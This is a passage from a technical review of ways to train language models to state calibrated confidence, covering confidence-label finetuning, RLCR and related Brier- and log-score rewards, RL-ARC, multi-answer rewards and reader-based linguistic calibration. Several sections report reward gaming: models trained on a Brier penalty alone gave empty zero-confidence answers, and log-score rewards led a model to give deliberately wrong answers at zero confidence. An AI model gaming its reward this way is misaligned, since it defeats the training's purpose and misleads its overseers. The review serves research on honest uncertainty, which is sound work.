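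The model first gives four sampled answers to each training question. For each answer, it then receives a prompt asking whether the answer is true or false, after several worked examples. Its raw confidence is

P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

where the probabilities are those of the next word. Isotonic regression then corrects these scores using separate questions with known answers, 2,000 from TriviaQA or 1,000 from AmbigQA, another set of factual questions. If answers with a raw score of 0.8 are right only 65% of the time, the corrected confidence is about 0.65.

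A table based on a survey of how people understand probability words converts the corrected score into a phrase:

| Probability | Examples of phrases |
|---|---|
| 100% | certain |
| 87–99% | almost certain, highly likely |
| 75–86% | very good chance, likely |
| 63–74% | I believe, probably |
| 40–62% | chances are about even |
| 18–39% | I doubt, unlikely |
| 2–17% | little chance, highly unlikely |
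| 0–1% | impossible |

The museum answer, with a corrected confidence of 60%, would get the phrase "chances are about even". Finally, the trainer limits the number of examples at each confidence level so that common levels don't dominate. The trainer then finetunes the model on the answers with their phrases.

On new questions from the same two sets, the phrases were well calibrated for both sizes of model, with or without instruction tuning. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a phrase at the beginning or in the middle influences the answer the model gives. Removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference.

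The evaluation converts each phrase back to a number with the same table, so it measures calibration for a reader who takes "probably" to mean exactly the number the table assigns it. Chaudhry and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it's unclear how well the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones.

The method also depends on the model's ability to judge its own answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the true-or-false scores remained poorly calibrated even after correction. Chaudhry and colleagues left that set out of the finetuning.

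### Distilling repeated samples

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer. They took 100 samples for each of 20,000 questions, grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated the share of samples in each group. Their questions were multiple-choice, so grouping mostly meant extracting the chosen option and ignoring punctuation and capitals. Open-ended questions would need another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

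Isotonic regression then corrects the shares. In the museum example, if only 45% of answers with a share of 0.6 are right, the corrected confidence for 1987 is 0.45. The method divides the confidence range into five equal levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", so the training example becomes "1987 (medium confidence)". The trainer may also include one wrong answer per question with its own confidence level. After finetuning on these examples, the model gives an answer and a confidence level without repeated sampling.

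The tests used Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B on MMLU and SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the original model when asked for its confidence, and the second is for the finetuned model.

| Model and test | AUROC | All answers that were right | Answers at the top two levels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 0.548 → 0.743 | 61.3% → 53.2% | 64.7% → 75.9% |
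| Ministral, MMLU | 0.587 → 0.693 | 63.7% → 60.1% | 64.3% → 76.6% |
| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.545 → 0.784 | 68.5% → 65.3% | 71.2% → 83.3% |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.539 → 0.632 | 72.1% → 71.2% | 73.8% → 80.0% |

Discrimination improved every time. It was also better than with a method that takes 20 samples for each new question, which had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67. Hager and colleagues don't report ECE, because their five phrases have no agreed numerical values, but they compare accuracy at each confidence level. Before training, 68.4% of Llama's lowest-confidence answers on SocialIQA were correct, compared with 65.1% of its highest-confidence answers. After training, accuracy rose with stated confidence.

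The isotonic step accounts for a large part of the gain. Without it, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.680 instead of 0.784. The step keeps the scores in order, so it probably helps by spreading answers more evenly over the five levels. If the raw shares are mostly high, nearly every training example would otherwise be labeled "very high confidence".

The finetuned models answered fewer questions correctly. The largest drop was on MMLU, where Llama lost 13% of its correct answers, and stating its confidence does not recover them. The size of this loss is uncertain because Llama scored between 51% and 61% on MMLU before finetuning, depending on the comparison method.

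The drop in performance was clearer in smaller models. T5-base, a model with about 220 million parameters, fell from 81.1% to 71.1% on questions about a given passage. With another small model, training on three wrong answers per question instead of none raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but reduced accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. The wrong answers provide examples of low confidence, but the model also learns to give those answers.

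### When the labels no longer fit the model

All these methods measure a model and then train it, and the training can make the measurements out of date. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as a model's description of its own expected behaviour. On this view, a label that is correct for one model can be wrong for another.

Labels from a different model are the extreme case. Suppose a large model correctly answers 90% of questions about the history of small railway museums. A small model finetuned on its labels may learn to state 90% confidence on any such question, including the many it can't answer. A large model finetuned on a small model's labels would learn to doubt facts it knows. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that labels that don't match the model's knowledge can lead to made-up expressions of confidence.

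Labels from an earlier state of the same model fit better but can still become inaccurate as finetuning changes the model's accuracy, which is the dynamic conflict that Zhu and colleagues described for refusal tuning. If finetuning lowers the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points on every question, the labels are ten points too high and can be corrected afterwards. If it improves some answers and worsens others, the labels also rank answers in the wrong order, which isotonic regression can't fix.

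Some designs limit the problem. Lin and colleagues graded the confidence on GPT-3's original answers, and Mielke and colleagues trained the chatbot to change its wording without changing its answer. Neither approach helps when a finetuned model has to produce new answers.

Earlier training can also distort the labels, because a model's record on questions it has practised is a poor guide to its chances on new ones. Hager and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on the questions they used to measure confidence. Its stated confidence levels had an AUROC of 0.873, slightly below the 0.892 from its word probabilities. For a similar model that hadn't seen the questions, the stated levels scored well above the word probabilities, at 0.751 against 0.667.

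*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tests the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The confidence label was 95% if all ten answers were right, 5% if none were, and a value in between otherwise. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most frequent answer was right. This lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509, because almost every remaining label was high and the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from.

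Cacioli then ran an unplanned second experiment that kept all the questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled labels stayed at chance. But accuracy on 1,000 new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the model stated either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. The reported percentages give these approximate counts:

| Stated confidence after training | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
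| 95% | 498 | 384 | 114 |
| 5% | 494 | 110 | 384 |

Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for almost every answer, including at least 405 wrong ones, so training reduced confident errors by more than two-thirds. A refusal would have withheld the 110 right answers that the model gave at 5% confidence, though a reader who took the 5% literally would ignore them. The model gave about 75 fewer right answers after training.

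Outdated labels may explain part of the miscalibration, since they described a more accurate model than the one training produced. But a fall in accuracy would make the stated confidence too high at both levels, and at the lower level it was too low, with 22% of the "5%" answers right. On 85% of the training questions, the model had got either all or none of its samples right, so it mainly learned two extreme labels. It then applied them to new questions that it couldn't separate as clearly into those two groups.

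Another method from 2026 addresses several of these faults. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, propose CalibSFT and test it mainly on Qwen3-8B, a newer open model that reasons before it answers. The model answers each question 50 times. The label for each response is

c = λq + (1 − λ)z

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right, z is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.5. If 30 of the 50 are right, q is 0.6, so the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average label is still 0.6, but the model also learns to distinguish between its right and wrong answers to the same question.

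The trainer then draws equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, because 61% of the original labels are exactly 0 or 1. When a response is wrong, the trainer trains the model only on the stated confidence, not on the reasoning or answer, so the model can learn to state low confidence in an error without learning to repeat it.

CalibSFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. Across 16 tests and five kinds of reward training, it improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same. These results don't show how well the examples work alone, and neither this study nor Cacioli's used a frontier model. The labels still describe the model as it was before finetuning, but the later reward training scores the model's current answers. ConfTuner, another finetuning method, replaces fixed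 confidence labels with a penalty based on the Brier score.

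## Which rewards lead a model to state its true confidence?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a formula gives each response a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The trainer needs a reference answer to each question but no confidence labels. Because the formula scores the answers the model currently gives, outdated labels are much less of a problem than in supervised finetuning. The formula determines whether the model learns to state its true confidence.

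### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability q of being right earns q on average and a refusal earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Benchmarks that count only right answers create the same incentive to guess.

This reward also ignores any confidence the model states. "1987, about 10%" and "1987, about 100%" get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor an accurate number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when asked for its confidence, the trained model gave 85% to 100% on almost every question, and these numbers distinguished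 correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

### Adding a penalty for misstated confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Let p be the stated confidence, and let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (p − v)². For an answer with a chance q of being right, the average penalty is

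q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

The Brier penalty is not a good reward by itself, because a model can avoid it completely by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward alone, after first training it for accuracy. The model soon gave only empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero.

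Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), therefore adds the penalty to the ordinary reward for being right:

R = v − (p − v)²

Substituting the average penalty from above gives an average reward of

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

Suppose the year 1987 in the museum example really has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
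|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that states its true confidence q earns q² on average. Because q² increases with q, the model also does best by choosing the most likely answer. If the three candidate years have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the model earns an average of 0.36, 0.09 or 0.01, depending on which it chooses. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0.

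The reward also increases with discrimination, which ECE does not measure. Model A from the first section gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and receives an average reward of 0.36. Model B gives half its answers 0.9 and the other half 0.3, so its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. Both models have the same accuracy and an ECE of zero.

However, the reward can't give the model information it lacks. The 60% confidence that the museum opened in 1987 is the model's average accuracy on questions that look alike to it. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy is to state that average for all of them.

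### Why the log score can reward deliberate errors

The other well-known proper scoring rule is the log score, which is ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Adding it to the reward for being right gives

R = v + v ln p + (1 − v) ln(1 − p)

For any given answer, a model still does best to state its true confidence, but it may earn more by giving a different answer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating that confidence earns an average of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, which is more. This is true whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

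Damani and colleagues derive a condition for avoiding this. The bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence, p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A bonus of 5 would lower the break-even point to about 2%, but no finite bonus would remove it.

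One test compared the Brier and log versions of the reward on an artificial task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model can also answer −1, which is never right. Trained with the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. Trained with the log version, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time and got none right.

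On HotpotQA, where most questions don't offer such an obvious way to exploit the reward, the log version didn't collapse. It was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%) and had a higher ECE (0.07 against 0.03). Whether a model learns to exploit the flaw in the log version depends on the data and probably on the model. Band and colleagues also use a log score as a reward, but they calculate it from a reader's forecast.

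### Stated confidence as a refusal policy

We can derive the same reward from refusal. Suppose a reader sets a threshold t and, as before, the model scores v − t for answering and 0 for declining.

Now let the model state a confidence p once, and apply a simple rule for each reader: show the answer if t is below p, and otherwise show "I don't know". If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is

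∫₀ᵖ (v − t) dt = pv − p²/2

Since v is either 0 or 1, v² equals v, and the RLCR reward expands to

v − (p − v)² = 2pv − p²

This is exactly twice the average score. A stated confidence therefore determines, for every threshold, whether the model answers or refuses. "1987, about 60%" counts as an answer for the quiz-writer, whose threshold is 0.5, and as a refusal for the plaque-buyer, whose threshold is 0.9.

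It also shows that the Brier penalty for misstating confidence is twice the average loss to readers. If the model states 80% when the true chance is 60%, the rule makes the wrong decision for readers with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. The average loss over all readers is ∫ (t − 0.6) dt from 0.6 to 0.8, or 0.02, which is half the Brier penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach this formula from slightly different scores in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Subtracting 2t − 1 from all three leaves 2(v − t) for answering and 0 for declining, without changing which choice is better. Because 2t − 1 averages to zero over all thresholds, their average reward is also 2pv − p².

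An even spread of thresholds is only one possible assumption about readers. Wu and colleagues also try one that gives most weight to readers who want an answer at almost any risk and readers who want near certainty. They use a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) and cut it off at ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. Apart from a scaling factor, averaging then gives

v ln(p/ε) + (1 − v) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

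with p also kept between ε and 1 − ε. This is the log score with a bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε) for being right, plus a constant. The bonus is exactly what Damani and colleagues' condition requires once p can't fall below ε. With ε at 0.01, for example, it is about 4.6. Limiting the range of stated confidence thus makes the log score safe to use.

### How well RLCR works

Both derivations describe the best possible behaviour on the training questions, but they don't guarantee that training will produce it or that it will carry over to other kinds of question.

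Damani and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The six other tests cover trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

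| Training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Six other tests: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and for refusing | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
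| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Its improvement in discrimination was less impressive. The average probability of the words in the answer, which requires no calibration training, had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. RLCR's advantage was clearer on the other tests, where word probabilities reached only 0.60.

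An AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69 is still low, slightly below the 0.71 at which refusal discarded about half of the correct answers in Yona and colleagues' simulation. The average calibration error on unfamiliar tests was 0.21, so readers can't take the model's percentages literally on those tests. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions over repeated attempts, its confidences often added up to more than 100%.

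The refusal-trained model in the table earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues argue that this reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%, and that a model which learns to decline difficult questions stops practising them. However, when testing the refusal-trained model, they told it never to decline so that they could measure its confidence on every question. The comparison therefore shows that RLCR produces better confidence scores, but not how many right answers the refusal-trained model would have withheld or how many errors it would have avoided.

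The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis does. A model rewarded only for right answers still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when prompted to analyse its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. On three mathematical tests, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the ordinary reward, while ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67. A separate confidence model had a higher AUROC, at 0.78. On other subjects, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

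Damani and colleagues then briefly finetuned the model, with supervision, on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR. AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

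### Training the confidence without the answer

Training can't teach a model to make deliberate errors if it can't change the model's answers. Damani and colleagues started with a model they had already trained for accuracy and applied the Brier penalty only to its analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, though not much about which answers were right.

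ConfTuner (2025) applies its Brier penalty to the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible confidence values. If P_k is the probability that the model will write k%, the penalty is

Σ P_k (k/100 − v)²

Averaged over right and wrong outcomes, this penalty equals Σ P_k (k/100 − q)² + q(1 − q). It is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to q. Hager and colleagues estimated q by sampling the model many times, but here the trainer only has to know whether each answer was right. The penalty also accounts for every percentage at once, whereas reinforcement learning would normally try one at a time.

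### Confidence works better than an instructed threshold

Wu and colleagues first tried to teach refusal directly. They put a randomly chosen threshold t in each prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t), so an error at a threshold of 0.9 lost nine points. The reward for answering is v − t divided by 1 − t, where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by 1 − t doesn't change whether answering or declining is the better decision.

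The training failed, as the model refused about equally often at every threshold and refused too much even when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. Wang and colleagues found that models without such training were similarly insensitive to stated penalties. Wu and colleagues blame the noise from random thresholds, since each response gives feedback about only one threshold, while scoring a stated confidence gives feedback about all of them.

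They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to state a confidence, and applied the threshold afterwards. All the training questions were mathematical. The next table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that avoids fixed bins. The critic is a second network that predicts the reward during training, and its prediction can serve as a confidence score.

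| Source of confidence | BeyondAIME: right | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Trained for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | – | – | – |
| Trained with the Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Trained with the log reward | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 | – | – | – |
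| Critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

The AUROC of 0.90 on mathematics is well above the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions, and accuracy didn't suffer. If one refuses every answer with less than 50% confidence, the decision to answer or refuse is correct for 78% of the Brier-trained model's responses, compared with 39% after ordinary training. But a model can check a mathematical solution by going over the steps, which it can't do with a half-remembered date.

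The SimpleQA results only partly support Wu and colleagues' description of calibration as a skill that carries over to facts the model was never trained on. Discrimination improved from near chance to 0.70, but the stated percentages were far too high for a model that was right 5.8% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.341, worse than the score of about 0.05 it would have received by stating 6% for every answer.

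The same test gives a range for how often each model was confidently wrong. With a threshold of 50%, the refusal decision was correct for 54.0% of the trained model's answers. The other 46.0% were either wrong answers above the threshold or right answers below it. Since only 5.8% of all answers were right, the model gave a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence on 40% to 46% of the questions. The same calculation gives 80% to 86% for the original model, so training roughly halved these errors, but they remained common.

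Wu and colleagues also had the model give a confidence for each step of a solution, but still based the reward only on the final answer. They combined the step confidences either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Multiplication lets the model be overconfident in every step and still report a low overall confidence, since ten steps at 80% multiply to only 11%. Taking the lowest encourages the model to find the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.788 when training used the lowest value and to 0.741 when it used the product.

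### RL-ARC and a second test of the earlier methods

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for its confidence p in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning behind it. When the answer is right, they subtract 0.4(p − r)² from the RLCR reward, which penalizes a gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, they subtract 0.15r², which penalizes confidence in the reasoning.

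With the extra terms, the best stated confidence is no longer exactly the true one. For a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is highest at p ≈ 0.57 and r ≈ 0.46. The shift in p is never more than about three percentage points, and it is in the opposite direction from the usual overconfidence.

Lee and Lee trained their method and the two earlier ones on the same mathematical problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on six mathematical tests and six tests of other reasoning and factual knowledge.

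| Training | Mathematics: right | AUROC | ECE | Other tests: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 66.0% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

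RL-ARC did best on both kinds of test, but outside mathematics its AUROC was only 0.04 higher than the untrained model's. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC and RLCR both raised AUROC outside mathematics only from 0.53 to 0.54. RL-ARC still reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.16.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-7B helps explain how calibration can improve so much while discrimination hardly changes. Lee and Lee randomly reassigned RL-ARC's confidence scores among the questions, which breaks any connection between a score and its answer. On the tests outside mathematics, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still far below the 0.50 of the model trained only for right answers. They correctly conclude that the improvement isn't solely due to a different spread of scores, but most of it remains after the shuffling, so on unfamiliar questions this model mainly learned to be less confident in general.

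These results are also weaker than the original ones. For RLCR trained on HotpotQA, Lee and Lee obtained an AUROC of 0.57 both on HotpotQA and elsewhere, while Damani and colleagues reported 0.69 and 0.68. The gap suggests that the improvement in discrimination is sensitive to details, but it doesn't show that either result is wrong, because the two groups used different training settings and partly different tests.

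The rewards also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 59.5% accuracy on mathematics when trained with the ordinary reward, 56.7% with RL-ARC and 52.1% with RLCR. Accuracy with RLCR was about an eighth lower than with the ordinary reward, even though RLCR's formula always favours the most likely answer. Lee and Lee didn't include a model trained to refuse, so their results can't show whether refusal would have reduced accuracy more.

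### Rewarding several answers at once

A single confidence doesn't tell the reader what else the answer might be. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to replies like "probably 1987, possibly 1989". The model gives K different answers, each with its own confidence, and earns

Σ v_i − (1/K) Σ (p_i − v_i)²

where v_i is 1 if answer i is right. Suppose the model gives all three museum years with their true chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. One of them is sure to be right, which earns 1, and the average penalty is (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09)/3 = 0.18, so the reply earns 0.82 on average. Leaving out a plausible year would forgo its chance of being right.

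Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that they sampled three times. On DDXPlus, which contains medical cases that can have several acceptable diagnoses, the three-answer model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65 for the RLCR model, and used 63% less text. But its top diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. Both models' top diagnoses were very well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.01 and 0.02.

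On programming tasks, the three-answer model averaged 1.38 correct programs per set, up from 0.89, and the accuracy of its first program rose from 27% to 48%. Its confidences were still poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.37 for the first program, down from 0.53.

On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, which have only one right answer, the three-answer model included that answer 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three samples from the single-answer model. However, its top answer was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although all three answers were usually wrong. A calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. The reward favours this, but the model rarely did it during training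 and so never learned to.

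## How can a long answer carry calibrated confidence?

The rewards described so far score one answer, or a short list of answers, to a single question. A paragraph about the railway museum makes many claims, and one confidence score can't describe them all. Suppose four of its claims each have a 95% chance of being true, and a fifth, that the museum opened in 1987, has a 60% chance. The average is 88%, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 49%. The plaque-buyer, who needs the date, would trust it too much if given only the 88%, and a reader given only the 49% would doubt that the museum occupies an engine shed.

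A single confidence score makes more sense for a mathematical solution than for a biography. One false step usually makes the solution's result wrong, so Wu and colleagues could sensibly combine the confidences of separate steps into one score. A biography with the wrong date of birth can still be right about everything else, so the reader needs a confidence score for each claim.

### Calibration through a reader

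A long answer is hard to score directly because it answers many possible questions and expresses doubt in many ways. Band and colleagues instead score the conclusions a reader draws from it. A model writes a paragraph, z, and the reader later uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a specific question, x. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts, f(x, z), are calibrated.

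The definition comes in stricter and looser versions. In the strictest, distribution calibration, every probability in the forecast has to be right. Among all the cases where a reader gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10%, the first must be true 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. The loosest, confidence calibration, concerns only the likeliest answer:

Pr(the likeliest answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β

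Band and colleagues use a 2021 theorem by Zhao and colleagues to match each version of calibration to a group of decisions. Confidence calibration is enough for a reader who, like the quiz-writer, will either use the most likely answer or leave it out. A reader who might order newspaper volumes for two different years needs the stricter version.

The theorem guarantees that such readers can't do better, on average, by swapping their best response to the forecast for the one that would suit someone with different stakes. The forecast can still be uninformative, since even Model A from the first section could meet this guarantee.

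### Summary distillation

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two steps. Both steps start from TriviaQA questions, which another model turns into requests such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is".

The first step, summary distillation, teaches the model to express confidence at all. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama writes eight paragraphs with random sampling. Claude 2, a larger model made by Anthropic, then merges them into one paragraph whose confidence phrases reflect how often each claim appears. For example, all eight paragraphs might place the museum in an old engine shed, while five date its opening to 1987 and three to 1989. The merged paragraph might then read: "The museum occupies an old engine shed. I estimate a 60% chance that it opened in 1987, though it may have been 1989." Finetuning on the merged paragraphs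 teaches Llama to write this way in a single attempt.

This uses repeated samples, as Hager and colleagues do, but takes eight instead of 100, so a claim's frequency can only be a multiple of 12.5%. Claude also has to judge which differently worded claims agree.

### Decision-based reinforcement learning

The second step rewards paragraphs that lead a reader to a good forecast. The basic reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the true answer. If the museum opened in 1989 and the paragraph led the reader to assign that year a probability of 30%, the reward is ln 0.3, or about −1.2.

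A log score was a problem in RLCR-style training because a model could deliberately give a wrong answer and state zero confidence in it. That strategy fails here because the question fixes which answer counts, and a paragraph that mentions only wrong answers gives the true one no probability.

Training needs far more forecasts than people could provide, so two small networks act as a surrogate reader. One extracts every possible answer to the question from the paragraph, and the other assigns each answer a probability. Both learn from 20,000 examples of forecasts by Claude, which is instructed to ignore its own knowledge and rely on the paragraph.

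The second network judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 100%. With the log reward alone, the model could profit from a paragraph that made the network give 100% to every candidate. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

R = ln f(true answer) − λ · |1 − Σ f(answer)|

If the probabilities sum to Z, where Z is above 1, the excess can raise the first term by at most ln Z, while the penalty is λ(Z − 1). The penalty is always larger when λ is above 1, and Band and colleagues set λ to 5. They also add a constant of 5, which doesn't affect which paragraph scores best, and treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to keep the logarithm finite.

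The next table applies this formula to the museum, with true chances of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three years. It leaves out the constant and assumes that the surrogate reader assigns each year the probability stated in the paragraph, and zero to any year the paragraph doesn't mention.

| What the paragraph says | Reward if 1987 | If 1989 | If 1992 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, without doubt | 0 | −9.2 | −9.2 | −3.7 |
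| 1987, with 60% confidence | −2.5 | −11.2 | −11.2 | −6.0 |
| 1987 (60%), 1989 (30%) or 1992 (10%) | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −0.9 |

The full list scores highest by a wide margin. The answer "1987, about 60%" scores lower than a bare "1987" because it leaves 40% of the probability unassigned. The reward therefore favours replies that name enough alternatives to account for all the probability, which is useful when the model knows the real candidates but less useful when it has to invent some.

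Finally, a KL penalty lowers the reward for text that the model from the first step would be unlikely to produce. This discourages odd wordings that earn a high reward from the surrogate reader but would mean little to a person.

### Results with simulated and human readers

The main comparison is with a Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning for factuality. Its training used the same questions but rewarded only paragraphs that contained the right answer, and the model doesn't express confidence.

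To test a model, Band and colleagues had it write a paragraph for each new question, then asked a reader for a forecast based on the paragraph. They treated the answer the reader rated most likely as the model's answer, and its probability as the model's confidence. Reader ECE is the expected calibration error of these forecasts. Claude was the reader for most tests, and crowdworkers also read the paragraphs for 1,008 TriviaQA questions. All training used TriviaQA. The other test sets were Jeopardy (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions), and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts).

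| Test | Factuality training: right | ECE | Summary distillation: right | ECE | Both steps: right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 0.359 | 62.5% | 0.162 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |

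The model with both training steps got at least as many answers right as the factuality-trained model on every test, so expressing doubt didn't reduce the number of correct answers. Band and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained to refuse.

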